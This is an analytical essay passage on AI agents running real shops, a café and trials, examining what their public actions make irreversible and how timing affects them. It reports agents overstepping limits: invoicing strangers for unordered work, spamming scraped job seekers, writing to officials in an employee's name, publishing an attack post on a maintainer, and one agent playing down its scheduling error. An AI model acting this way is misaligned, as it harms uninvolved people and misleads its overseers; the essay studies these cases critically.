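The shop has lost money steadily. According to Observer, Luna estimated monthly costs of about $14,300 against revenue of $6,000 to $8,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter for the local news site SFGATE who visited in September. Screens in the shop showed that the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and the reporter blamed the cost of running the model, which far exceeded what the shop took in. The two accounts roughly agree, since five months at Luna's estimated shortfall would come to between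 $31,000 and $42,000. The reporter arrived on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. To buy a can of soda, the reporter had to explain to Luna over the phone that it was not a lollipop. There was a clerk at the counter, but the clerk was not allowed to sell it.

The loss is weak evidence of whether the agent was trying to succeed in a normal market, because the people around it were not trying to. SFist (2026) reports that the founders did not expect the business to be lucrative. A clerk told Axios, "We're not pushing sales" (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). The shop can survive a run of bad months that would worry an ordinary shopkeeper, because its owners want to see what goes wrong.

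### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Human baristas make the coffee, and Mona handles hiring, ordering and negotiating, mostly by email and Slack. Its emails and orders do go through. When it applied for an alcohol licence, it wrote to the authorities in the name of an Andon Labs employee. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports that it missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to buy emergency supplies from a grocery delivery service. One of those deliveries arrived at five in the morning and brought a barista in on his day off.

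Mona has less human backup than the agent in Project Vend had, but it has some. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the news agency AFP that Mona had set a good salary and that the company would have stepped in if it hadn't. The same report, carried by Nova News as *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, includes a barista's complaint that Mona messages him at all hours of the night and regularly asks him to pay for purchases with his own money. So when the agent runs short, a member of staff may end up paying.

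Accounts differ on whether the customers are ordinary strangers. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) reports that most of them order, sit down and leave without a second thought, while AFP reports 50 to 80 "curious" customers a day. Staff have also turned the agent's mistakes into an attraction, a "Hall of Shame" shelf where customers can see the strange things Mona has ordered (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

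Reports of the café's results cover only its first weeks, and they support opposite headlines. In two weeks it took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,660, which PYMNTS called a boom. More than a quarter of that probably came from two deals that depended on publicity. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry carry its name.

By May, sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of the original budget remained, according to an Associated Press report in Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, puts the budget at $21,000 and blames the spending on needless supplies, including 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Andon Labs blames set-up costs. PYMNTS reports that one of Mona's first tasks was to meet a deadline for a $13,000 deposit. If that deposit came out of the budget,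 it would account for most of the money spent, and the supplies for little of it.

### Bottleneck Labs: complete freedom for three days

One trial did not involve Andon Labs. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026) describes a 72-hour trial of seven agents, each running on the leading model from a different company or model family. Each agent had an unlocked computer, an email address, an account for taking payments, and a checking account with $300. The prompt was to make as much money as possible, starting immediately.

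No person approved what these agents sent or bought, so their actions affected the public directly. Together they sent 2,797 emails and spent about $360 of their $2,100. They attracted 11 real visitors and no customers, and the only revenue was $5 that one agent had paid itself. Running the models cost the company about another $2,800. The people who dealt with the agents were strangers who had not asked to take part, including job seekers whose addresses one agent had collected from a public forum.

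Two agents sent invoices to strangers for work that nobody had ordered. The operators halted both runs and voided the invoices only after complaints came in, so those two agents ran for less than the full three days. Almost every agent also chose to sleep for most of its time, which shortened the effective trial further.

Bottleneck Labs is by far the best case for outside checking because it published the full traces, meaning every message, tool call and piece of recorded reasoning. An outsider can check what an agent did before a dubious decision without relying on excerpts the operator chose.

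### How the evidence can mislead

The lack of a controlled comparison matters most for Project Vend's second phase, in which the model, tools, instructions and management all changed and Anthropic kept adjusting the set-up. Anthropic credits much of the improvement to procedures that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before replying, and suspects that the chief executive agent did not help. Anthropic's employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts, which may explain part of the improvement.

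Bottleneck Labs came closer to a comparison, since its seven agents had the same money, equipment and prompt. But it ran each model only once, so the differences between them could be luck. No trial included a person doing the same job. Someone with $300 and three days might also earn nothing, and a new gift shop with a human manager might also lose $40,000 by its fifth month.

Any of these cases can still serve as a counterexample, but none can show what caused a good month. The cases are also not fully independent, because Andon Labs was involved in all but one.

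Most of the detailed accounts come from companies with something to sell. In September 2026, Andon Labs opened the platform behind its businesses to other users, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except to market the company. A firm that tests AI systems also benefits from interesting failures, so its reports of failure aren't necessarily candid. Backlund complained to Observer that a focus on the failures hides how capable the agents are.

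Many of the press articles repeat the same agency report or company post, so they add less independent evidence than their number suggests. Some of the figures come from the agent itself. *On Running a Real Business*, a page in Luna's voice, reported 13 days after the opening that revenue was growing. That claim should be trusted about as much as any new shop's description of itself. Visits by outsiders such as the SFGATE reporter deserve more weight, though each covers only about an hour.

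Customers also distort the results. Andon Labs says that people at every site usually make several attempts a day to fool its vending agents or get them to misbehave. It accepts that this may make the tests less realistic, in exchange for free safety testing. The pranks make an agent look worse at business than it would be with ordinary customers. They also make its commitments look easier to undo, because a colleague who talks an agent into selling a truck for a dollar doesn't expect to receive the truck.

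In the public shops, by contrast, curiosity brings in people who might never visit an ordinary gift shop. The marketing professor David Schweidel points out that the neighbourhood is receptive to new technology and that nobody yet knows whether customers will return once the novelty fades, according to World Journal's *AI老闆操辦一切 這家舊金山選物店從採購、雇人到結帳全不是真人*, a Chinese-language summary of USA Today reporting.

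An agent's incompetence can come from its harness, training or tools, and is easily mistaken for a fact about software in general. According to Hanna Petersson, Mona ordered too much because old orders dropped out of its context window, leaving it no record of them. A harness that kept better notes could fix that. Anthropic similarly attributes Claudius's generosity to training that rewards helpfulness, and many of its other errors to poor tools. Better tools and prompts did reduce the losses in phase two, which partly supports this explanation.

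Other failures came from how people had set up the deployment around the agent. The Next Web describes two visitors from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division who tried to buy mugs at Andon Market in June. Luna was offline, and the clerk couldn't take their money because nobody had authorised it. The sale then took about two weeks of emails. An owner could have prevented most of that delay by letting the clerk use the till.

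Human help can hide an agent's incompetence just as easily. The clerk at Andon Market told the magazine IEEE Spectrum that it was almost as if he were running the store alongside an AI with a checklist. If so, the agent's apparent persistence over five months was partly due to his work.

The cases differ most in how long they lasted. Project Vend's first phase ran for about a month and its second for several months. Andon Market had been open for five months when the SFGATE reporter visited. The café's published results cover a few weeks, and Bottleneck Labs' agents ran for three days at most. The last row of the table lists what each case is best suited for.

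| | Project Vend, phase one | Project Vend, phase two | Andon Market | Stockholm café | Bottleneck Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About a month | Several months | Five months by September 2026 | A few weeks of published results | 72 hours at most |
| Money | Real payments from staff; pretend wholesaler | Real | $100,000 and a three-year lease | Budget of $21,000 | $300 for each of seven agents |
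| Customers | Anthropic's employees | Mostly Anthropic's employees, plus one newsroom | The public, many of them curious | The public, many of them curious | Strangers who received unrequested emails; no buyers |
| Freedom to act | Email never left the experiment | Free to make promises; a person completed purchases | Spent by card; people reviewed the dismissal | Ordered supplies and wrote to officials | No approval step |
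| Logs | Excerpts and a chart | Excerpts and charts | Excerpts; sales on display in the shop | Anecdotes and totals | Full traces |
| Human help | Restocking, and playing the supplier | Restocking, approvals, rescues and constant adjustment | Clerks, legal employer, prompting | Baristas; the company ready to step in over pay | Operators halted two runs and voided invoices |
| Business result | Lost money | Loss-making weeks largely gone | $100,000 down to $60,000 | Under $5,000 left in May 2026 | No revenue from customers |
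| Best use as evidence | How an agent handles its own notes over weeks | What an agent promises when it cannot spend | Effects that build up over months | Suppliers and staff who don't wait | What strangers receive before anyone intervenes |

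## Testing for resettability: what can be undone after an agent acts in public

Resetting a digital environment can mean three different things. An agent reset restores the agent's saved state: its notes, its recent conversation and the settings of its harness. A world reset returns the agent's surroundings to an earlier condition and leaves the agent as it is. A joint reset returns both to the same earlier moment. Once an agent deals with the public, its operator can still do an agent reset but can no longer do a world reset or a joint reset.

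### Restoring the agent, the world or both

Joint resets are routine in training and testing. Reinforcement learning usually divides training into episodes. Christov-Moore and colleagues describe how the end of an episode returns both the agent's state and the environment's state to a starting point, whether the episode went well or badly. The program keeps what it learned, but the damage it did in one episode doesn't carry over to the next. A test sandbox, an enclosed computer environment that engineers can discard after each run, does much the same for a trained agent.

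Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, shows that the operations can be done separately even on one computer. Its harness can copy a file before the agent edits it. According to Anthropic's documentation, restoring those copies returns the files to their earlier content and leaves the conversation intact. This small world reset can leave the agent with a conversation about fixing a bug that is now back in the code. A menu also lets the user restore the files and the conversation together, which is a small joint reset.

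Both depend on what the harness recorded. Anthropic warns that the menu normally misses changes the user made by hand or another session made at the same time. Restoring files also does not unsend an email the agent sent while working.

A world reset therefore requires somebody to control everything the agent has affected. Engineers have that control in a sandbox, but nobody has it in a deployment. In the mug shop, for example, the operator controls neither the bank's records nor the customer. The operator cannot do a joint reset either, because it includes a world reset. The operator can still reset the agent, whose state is data stored on machines that the operator runs or rents.

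After an agent acts in public, its operator can still restore what it owns. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which a single agent ran a small phone app. In the last 12 hours, the agent changed the app's price six times, and just before the deadline it made the app free. The company could restore the old price in a minute. The agent also emailed the founder of a support group for people with irritable bowel syndrome and got him to agree to post about the app on the group's forum. Bottleneck Labs could ask him to take such a post down, but he could refuse.

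Resetting a sandbox undoes only the changes made inside it, and in 2026 AI developers disclosed that agents under test had acted on real systems outside it.

### Reversal and compensation

Christov-Moore and colleagues measure how irreversible a change is by the time and energy needed to undo it, which works well for jars and lids. They put states that no amount of time or energy can undo, such as an agent's death, at the far end of the scale. They add a separate scale for how far a change narrows what can happen afterwards. A change may take little time and energy to undo and still rule out most options, as when a shop mislays its only key on a Saturday night.

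The measure is harder to apply to messages and payments, because "undo" can mean two things. Suppose someone types the wrong account number into a banking form. If the bank has not yet sent the money, cancelling the instruction reverses the mistake, and later events go as they would have without it. If the money has already arrived, the recipient can send it back, which compensates for the mistake. Both balances are right again, but the history contains two payments instead of none, and the sender's rent payment may have bounced in the meantime.

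An action that cannot be reversed can still be compensated for with little effort. The mug shop, for example, could have corrected its £36 quotation with a single email. But the correction would have worked only if the café owner had read it, believed it and not yet acted on the first message, and the shop controlled none of these. An investigator therefore has to record both how much effort a remedy took and whether it reversed the action or compensated for it.

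### Fifty invoices from a stranger

The invoices in the seven-agent trial, where no person approved what the agents sent, are an example of all of this. An agent running Qwen 3.8, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, set up a service called CodeProbe that sold inspections of publicly available computer code. The agent wrote free reports on strangers' projects and emailed them to the owners. When it reached its mail provider's sending limit, it bought a subscription to a second provider, Mailjet, and sent 113 more messages before Mailjet temporarily blocked the account.

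The agent then turned to Stripe, the payments company that handled its sales, because Stripe itself emails invoices to the people being billed. According to Bottleneck Labs, the agent sent 50 invoices of $49 to $599, totaling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. In its recorded reasoning, the agent considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that billing for a deeper report was a legitimate sales step because the recipients had already received a free one. Another agent, running xAI's Grok 4.5, also ran into limits on its email and sent invoices for $81.

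Bottleneck Labs said in its notice that it voided all the bills "immediately". It acted only on complaints, so "immediately" describes how quickly it responded, not how long the bills stood. According to etailment's *KI-Agenten* (2026), a German trade-press summary, the people affected in the Grok agent's case had complained in public.

The operators undid the charges by voiding the invoices in Stripe, which left the recipients with nothing to pay. This took little effort, so on the graded measure the invoices, the most alarming thing the agents produced, were also among the easiest to undo. It helped that nobody had paid. If a company had paid a $599 invoice without checking it, Bottleneck Labs would have had to send a refund, and the company would have been without the money until the refund arrived.

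Even voiding the invoices did not put Stripe's records back as they were. According to Stripe's *Invoice states*, a sender can delete an invoice only while it is a draft, and a finalized invoice cannot become a draft again. The sender can change the status of an unpaid finalized invoice, for example to void. Voiding therefore cancelled the debts completely, but the records still show that an agent billed these people and that someone later cancelled the bills.

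Nobody had paid, so nobody needed financial compensation. Bottleneck Labs also disabled the agents' email and other accounts, which stopped further messages but made no difference to anyone who had already opened one.

The emails account for most of what nobody could restore. If each of the 2,797 took ten seconds to read and delete, they used a little under eight hours of strangers' time in total, spread over many people. The loss is real but small, and an argument about irreversibility should not overstate it.

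The burden was spread less evenly than an average suggests. The Grok agent had started a CV-rewriting service called ApplyBoost and collected about 780 addresses that job seekers had posted on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Some wrote back to tell it to stop. One started a public thread to ask whether anyone else was getting ApplyBoost's messages, which by then were arriving about three times a day.

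A June 2026 post, copied on Frontpage, describes how such mail can harm a job seeker beyond wasting ten seconds. The writer had been out of work for six months when he received an automated-looking sales message in reply to his comment in a hiring thread. He wrote that any email about his search brought a moment of hope, and that each disappointment was a minor cut but the cuts compounded. He was complaining about other senders, two months before ApplyBoost existed, so his post is evidence of the kind of harm such mail can do, not of what happened in this trial. People who get enough of these messages may start to ignore real offers or stop posting their addresses, and deleting the agent's files would not restore their trust.

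Bottleneck Labs could reply to the complaint thread but could not withdraw it, because it belongs to the person who wrote it and the forum that hosts it. The Qwen agent also persuaded a developer to recommend CodeProbe on social media in exchange for a free report, and he wrote that he had found it useful. He decides whether to keep or delete that recommendation, whatever the company does with the agent.

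### A post about a named person

Spam does a little harm to many people, but in February 2026 an agent's actions harmed one man in particular. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* is the first-hand account of Scott Shambaugh, an engineer and volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the library's code. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions.

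The agent then published a blog post about Shambaugh. 404 Media, a technology news site, quotes the agent's complaint that Shambaugh had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors", and reports that the agent accused him of gatekeeping. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to the agent's post rather than to his own account or the original discussion. This is the injured party's impression of the comments he happened to read, but it is still evidence that some strangers formed a view of him from the agent's text.

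The news site Ars Technica then ran an article on the affair that contained quotations Shambaugh had never written. He pointed this out, and the site admitted that AI had fabricated them and withdrew the article. Ars Technica controlled its own pages completely, so this was about as close to a reversal as a publisher can come. Yet a copy survives in a web archive, to which Shambaugh himself links, and the withdrawal did not make people forget what they had already read.

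Shambaugh had already worried about how other agents would read the attack. In a passage quoted on jmason.ie (2026), he expects that a person who found it by searching for his name would be confused, but would with luck ask him about it or look up the original discussion. He doubts that another agent would do the same. He saw the article with the invented quotations as an early example of this problem.

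Willison (2026) notes in *12th February 2026* that the agent later posted an apology. The man who ran it came forward anonymously, and The Decoder, a news site about AI, quotes his message to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." An apology offers some compensation by giving readers a second text to weigh against the first, but it helps only those who see both.

Shambaugh wrote in a later post, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, that the agent ran on a sandboxed virtual machine with separate accounts, which kept the operator's personal data from leaking. This did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent could still publish through its accounts. The operator could have wiped the virtual machine at any time but left the agent running for six days after the attack.

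It is not certain how much of this the agent did unprompted. The operator says that he neither asked for the post nor read it before it went out, and that his usual instructions were a few words long, but he is anonymous and has reasons to play down his role. 404 Media calls the agent "alleged" and warns that people have passed off human activity as the work of AI in other cases. But Actuarial Review, which interviewed Shambaugh, reports 59 hours of continuous activity by the agent, which is easier to explain if a program was doing most of the work. This uncertainty matters much less for resettability than for judging the agent's initiative, since the post would be equally hard to recall if a person had dictated every line.

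The harm also had limits. Shambaugh told the magazine that he was never afraid, though he thinks the system is not ready for agents like this one. He had a blog, technical standing and a story that journalists wanted to tell. Someone without any of these would have found the post much harder to answer.

### What makes an act final

An invoice, an email and a blog post are all data, and whoever controls the machine that holds them can alter them. Stripe's documentation, for example, describes how to move a paid invoice back to open. An agent cannot erase a bill because Stripe controls the records and lets the sender change an issued invoice only in certain ways, not because of any physical limit. Similarly, a bank can change an account balance in a second, but the agent that sent the money cannot.

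Recipients also keep copies of what an agent sends them. Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, received unsolicited emails from an agent that described itself as an instance of Claude with a server, $4.75 in a cryptocurrency wallet and 24 hours to turn that into $10. He didn't need the agent's permission to publish them in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, and neither the agent nor whoever ran it could recall them from his inbox or from his readers.

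Finality of this kind therefore depends on how a society divides control over records, which can be changed. Fortune (2026) reports a proposal called the Agentic Risk Standard, from researchers at Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia University and elsewhere, which would do for agents' transactions what escrow, insurance and clearinghouses do for ordinary ones. Escrow keeps a payment reversible for a while, because a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed, whereas insurance compensates for a loss after it happens. Wider use of escrow would make some of what agents do easier to undo.

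Better records alone would not make an agent's public actions reversible. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) begins with a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. If the agent buys one anyway, a perfect log would record the payment but would not return the money. The user needs a shop that accepts returns or a card company that will reverse the charge. In a sandbox, an accurate record of the earlier state is enough to restore it, because the people who hold the record also control everything it describes.

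Memory is different from all of these because no institution administers it. A court that orders someone to pay damages or take down a page can't also order readers to forget what they read.

### Whether social finality is enough

On the 4E view, a sent invoice still differs from a burned hand because the irreversibility that matters to a mind is in the body. A cook who burns her hand has to go on cooking with it, and the injury changes what she can do and how she does it. The 50 invoices affected the people who received them but left the Qwen agent's model, harness and tools unchanged, and the operators could have restored the agent to its state an hour before it sent the first one. Enactivists can add that a burn heals at the pace of living tissue whatever anyone decides, while an invoice is final only by a convention that Stripe could abolish.

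The appeal to convention is the weaker half of this reply. Much of what binds people to their past is also conventional, including leases, criminal convictions and reputations among suppliers. A shopkeeper who has signed a bad lease can't escape it by pointing out that landlords and courts could agree to tear it up. If finality that rests on convention doesn't count for software, it shouldn't count for her either, and much of the human world would then be resettable. Under Agre and Horswill's distinction between embedding and embodiment, leases and reputations belong to an agent's embedding, its place among other agents and institutions.

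The point about where the change happens is much stronger, and the deployments support it. They refute the demanding form of the earlier claim about the world, that no software agent has to keep working among the results of its own acts in a world that people can't reset. The Qwen agent kept working after its own mail got it blocked, and the block led it to the invoices. MJ Rathbun stayed active for days while people argued about its post. The evidence is firmer for Qwen because Bottleneck Labs published its full record, while much of the evidence for MJ Rathbun depends on the operator's word.

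But neither case gives the agent an unrepeatable past of its own. An operator could have restored either agent's notes exactly as they were before the trouble started, but could not have returned the agent to its old situation. Like the mug shop's agent after its restoration, a Qwen agent put back to the moment before its first email would have received replies to messages that its notes did not mention. A person who loses her memory after an accident similarly has letters and debts she doesn't remember, but she still has scars from the accident.

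## Testing for turn-taking: whether the world waits for the agent

An operator cannot return customers to an earlier moment or pause them while an agent works. Most environments in which researchers test agents do pause while the agent works. *ARE* (2025), a paper from Meta about building test environments, gives SWE-bench and τ-bench as examples. In SWE-bench an agent tries to repair faults in real software, and in τ-bench it serves simulated customers. If the agent spends an hour on its next step, the fault is unchanged and the customer is no less patient.

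*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) lists Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business that Andon Labs built to test agents, among the benchmarks whose environments change only when the agent acts.

Pausing lets researchers compare a slow model with a fast one, and it keeps a server fault in the middle of a test from spoiling the result. But a paused test measures only whether an agent picks the right action, not whether it does so in time.

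### The real-time objection

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder and the linguist Robert Port used this feature to argue against treating minds as computers. They argued that cognitive processes "always unfold in real time", while a computation is a sequence of steps. A description of those steps leaves out time, because a program fixes their order but not how long each one takes. Long division, for example, gives the same answer whether it takes a second or a week.

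They proposed describing minds as dynamical systems, meaning sets of quantities that influence each other as they change over time. A standard example comes from J. A. Scott Kelso's experiments on finger movements. People who wag both index fingers in time with a metronome usually move them either in step or in opposition. When the metronome passes a certain speed, people moving their fingers in opposition suddenly switch to moving them in step. In Kelso's model, the increase in speed is enough to produce the switch, and the model contains no instruction for it. In a later article, van Gelder defended the general hypothesis that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, and treated how far it is true as an empirical question.

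*The Place of Time in Cognition* (2020) finds two claims in the objection and rejects both. One is that time is continuous, so a mind is in some state at every instant, whereas a computation jumps from state to state. The paper argues that not every physical change is a change of mind. In a fraction of a second, a person's muscle fibres contract imperceptibly, and materialism doesn't imply that her thoughts have changed too.

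The other claim is that the timing of events always matters to how a cognitive system works. Defenders of the computer model deny this. The paper describes the position of the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who held that the time an operation takes is a property of the hardware. On his view, dividing 256 by 16 is the same mental operation in a fast brain, a slow brain or a machine.

A shop can show whether timing matters to an agent's work, though not whether thoughts change continuously. Unlike the answer to a division problem, a correct answer to a customer may be worthless if it comes late, and if the customer leaves, that changes what the agent has to deal with next.

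### Opening hours, staff and deliveries

In a deployment, the agent's surroundings change in real time. Luna set Andon Market's opening hours itself, according to the trade site blooloop. After that, opening time would arrive whether or not everything was ready.

SFist reports that Luna forgot to schedule anyone to work on opening day, then contacted its new employees and got one to come in at the last minute. ABC7 New York's *This San Francisco store is run by artificial intelligence* describes a three-day gap in the staff schedule, which may be the same mistake. Backlund told the station that Luna afterwards wrote several messages apologising for the schedule and playing the problem down.

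In a test that paused between its actions, Luna could have noticed the unfilled shift at any point and filled it without loss. Here it had only until the shop was due to open. This is good evidence that the shop's world did not wait for Luna, but much weaker evidence about software, since human managers also forget to fill shifts.

Nobody messages the agent about an unassigned shift, so nothing prompts the harness to call the model. To catch the gap, an agent needs a reason to check the schedule when nothing has happened. The wholesaler's deadlines that Mona kept missing were similar, since a deadline can also pass without producing a message.

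In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a tool for setting reminders for itself. An agent that promises a delivery on Thursday can use such a tool to have the harness call the model on Thursday morning. This works only if the model thinks to set the reminder, so it has to foresee the deadline rather than notice when it silently arrives.

### A customer who waits ten minutes

A simple calculation shows how much a paused test can miss. Suppose the agent running the online mug shop wakes every 30 minutes and immediately answers all its messages. Thirty customers write each day, each equally likely to do so at any moment. A customer who gets no answer within ten minutes buys elsewhere.

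The agent answers in time only the customers who write in the ten minutes before it wakes, so it keeps ten of the thirty and the other twenty leave. If the model also needs two minutes to write its replies, a customer has to write between two and ten minutes before the replies go out, so the agent keeps only eight of the thirty. In general, the share it keeps is the customer's patience minus the model's writing time, divided by the interval between wakings, up to a maximum of one.

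If the test paused while the agent worked, the same agent would answer all thirty in time, because nobody's ten minutes would run out. Its model, notes and replies could be identical in both cases.

The operator could have the harness wake the agent more often, a method called polling. Waking it every eight minutes would keep every customer, but it would mean 180 wakings a day instead of 48. With thirty customers a day, the agent would find no new message on at least 150 of those wakings, and the operator would pay for each one.

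She could also have the harness call the model whenever a message arrives. Every customer would then get a reply after two minutes, unless the agent is busy. If it is spending 15 minutes comparing suppliers and the harness holds new messages until it finishes, a customer who writes in the first seven minutes waits too long and leaves. A better harness would insert the new message between two steps of the job, so that the model could answer the customer and then return to the suppliers.

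These assumptions favor the agent in one respect, because most customers who write to a shop will wait longer than ten minutes. Commerce by email allows hours or days for a reply, so most of the deployments put only mild pressure on an agent to act quickly. A customer standing in Andon Market who has to speak to Luna to pay will wait much less time. None of the agents has had to react within a fraction of a second, as a person does when catching a falling cup.

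### Gaia2: a simulation that keeps running

Digital environments don't always wait for the agent, even when there are no customers or wholesalers to drive events. Other users could change the files of Etzioni's softbot at any time. Gaia2, a benchmark that Meta built on the ARE platform, is a more controlled example. Its 1,120 scenarios take place in a simulated smartphone with email, chat, a calendar, taxis and other apps. Everything in it is synthetic, but the simulated clock advances while the model is computing, and events can happen before the model has finished.

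*ARE* describes a scenario in which a user asks the agent to forward a password to his father as soon as his mother sends it. The agent asks her for it in the chat app and looks for her answer there, but she replies by email while it is still searching. The agent has to drop the search, read the email and forward the password.

One group of scenarios tests timing directly. In one, the agent must message several colleagues to ask who will order a cab, and order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. Froger and colleagues ran these scenarios in a default mode, which counted the model's computing time against the clock, and an "instant" mode, which didn't. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 8.1% of the scenarios in the default mode and 26.7% in the instant mode. GPT-5, set to reason at length, went from 0.0% to 34.4%.

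Since the tasks were the same, the gain in the instant mode measures how much slowness hurt each model's performance. Slowness was only part of the difficulty, because GPT-5 still failed about two thirds of the scenarios when thinking took no time. Some of those failures may come from the harness, which made only one tool call at a time, although some scenarios needed several actions within a narrow window.

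In the default mode, more reasoning improved GPT-5's ordinary work and damaged its timing:

| GPT-5 setting | Carrying out long tasks | Tasks with deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| Low reasoning | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| High reasoning | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Several generations of models have replaced these, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The pattern may persist in newer models, because an agent that reasons for longer uses more of the time before a deadline, though faster hardware would reduce the delay. Froger and colleagues suggest that agents should think briefly about routine matters and reserve long reasoning for hard ones.

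Gaia2's world also waits in some respects. The simulation pauses between turns until the user writes again. When an agent asks to wait, the clock skips ahead to the next event, so a scenario lasting hours takes minutes to run. To keep server faults from affecting the scores, the researchers can also stop the simulation while the model responds and then add the time the response would have taken. The engineers decide when time passes for the agent, so even a simulation with no real customers shows that whether a digital environment waits is a design choice.

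### Sleeping through a trial, talking through the night

Agents that control their own time have used it oddly. In the 72-hour trial by Bottleneck Labs, each agent could choose to sleep, which meant that the harness would not call the model again for a while. Almost every agent slept for most of its time, and one, running Meta's Muse, slept for over 40 hours straight. A person who slept eight hours a night would have slept for a total of 24 hours over the same period.

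Some waiting made sense, because an agent that has emailed strangers can't make them answer sooner by checking its inbox every minute. But the agents were supposed to be making money, and one that slept for 40 hours could neither answer a reply nor try something else. Saving money doesn't obviously explain the sleep either, because the company paid to run the models and sleeping did nothing to preserve an agent's $300.

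In Project Vend, by contrast, Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and its chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, had been chatting all night, and that the conversation had drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". In one message, Cash celebrated an achievement that it said took 12 hours and 47 minutes. Cash also claimed an infinite pipeline of business across four continents in that message, so the figure is not very reliable, but Anthropic confirms that the chats lasted through the night.

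Anthropic required Claudius to report to Cash in a Slack channel made for the two of them, so they could keep this up while the office was empty. If each message there makes the harness call the other agent, and neither model ever leaves a message unanswered, the exchange has no natural end. People who chat late get tired or have to work in the morning, but neither limit applied to the agents. Anthropic eventually stopped the rambling with firmer instructions.

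In a third case, described in The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, Andon Labs gave Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok a radio station each, with $20 and control over the music, the talk and the finances. A station has to fill the air at every moment, so the agents could not fall behind as a shop's agent can. Grok nevertheless repeated one weather message every three minutes for 84 days, or about 40,000 times at that rate, though the weather must have changed many times in that period.

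Grok's station kept to a timetable without following what was going on outside, so calling a model frequently isn't enough to keep it aware of current events. Much of the problem may come from the harness. Andon Labs told The Decoder that its technical framework for the stations was too simple, though it said this to explain their poor business results, and it later moved them to the harness it uses for the shop and the café. After Grok's station switched to a newer version of the model in May, only about 3% of the 5,404 messages it generated contained any spoken words.

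### What happens between calls

The claim that digital environments wait for the agent is therefore false, but the model still does nothing between calls. The harness, which is also part of the agent, may keep a timer running, but the timer only counts and does not respond to the customer who is losing patience.

An agent therefore has to find out how long it has been asleep. The text the model receives after 40 hours of sleep may differ from the text it would receive after 40 minutes only in the time stamps and the new messages. ARE gives its agents a tool for checking the time because they have no other way to know it. A person who wakes from a long sleep can also be wrong about the hour, but she wakes hungry and stiff because her body kept changing while she slept.

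The model also receives no new input while it is working. In Gaia2's harness, notifications wait in a queue and enter the text just before the next call, so an email that arrives while the model is writing can't affect what it writes until then. *Interaction Models*, an announcement from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the same problem in conversation. An ordinary model can't perceive what the user is doing while the user speaks, and it receives nothing new during its own reply.

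The company has built a model that narrows the gap. It takes in a 200-millisecond slice of sound, video or text, produces 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats, so it can interrupt and can listen while it talks. If a user pauses for four seconds, the model receives twenty slices with no speech in them, so the length of the pause is part of its input. The company tested whether the model could speak at set times, for example by reminding someone to breathe in and out every four seconds. A separate model works in the background on anything that needs longer reasoning.

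Thinking Machines reports that, on one test, its model takes 0.40 seconds to respond after a speaker finishes, compared with 1.18 seconds for the fastest setting it lists for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0. These are the developer's measurements of its own research preview. Continuous sound and video quickly fill the model's context, which the company says remains a problem in very long sessions, so the model could not yet be left listening in a shop for a month.

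The minutes or hours when a model is idle between calls are thus a design choice, and a shop's agent has them because running it constantly would be expensive and mostly useless. The new models still have some gaps. The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out that a language model is always either reading input or producing output, and that this one just switches between them in very small pieces. The client program sends each 200-millisecond slice as a separate request, so even this model runs only when called, five times a second.

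Whether the remaining gap matters depends on which part of the real-time objection one accepts. If a mind needs a distinct state at every instant, no digital program meets that requirement, at least when described as a program. But a processor is also a physical device whose voltages change continuously, so the objector has to explain why continuous change is relevant in a brain but not in a chip. *The Place of Time in Cognition* argues that van Gelder and Port had no such explanation, because they assumed that continuous physical change in the brain is cognitive change.

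If the objection is that timing must affect the process, the new model partly meets it, since a long pause and a short one lead to different computations. But an engineer could record the slices and send them to the model an hour apart, and the model would receive exactly the same sequence. A clock reading in each slice would reveal the delay, unless the engineer altered the clock as well. A person would notice if someone spoke to them at one syllable an hour. This difference does seem to come from software, because a program that takes data as input can run on the same data at any speed. It is closely related to people's ability to pause a program without loss.

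### Whether an agent that sets its own timer starts its own activity

If Claudius uses the reminder tool to ask for a call on Thursday morning and the call comes, it is unclear whether Claudius or the harness began Thursday's work. This matters to enactivists because *Transforming Agency* lists being the source of one's own interactions with the world as one condition for agency.

The operator wrote the first instruction, and each later call traces back to it through messages and timers, but that doesn't mean she began everything. A shopkeeper opens her own shop in the morning, even though her decisions also trace back to things she didn't choose.

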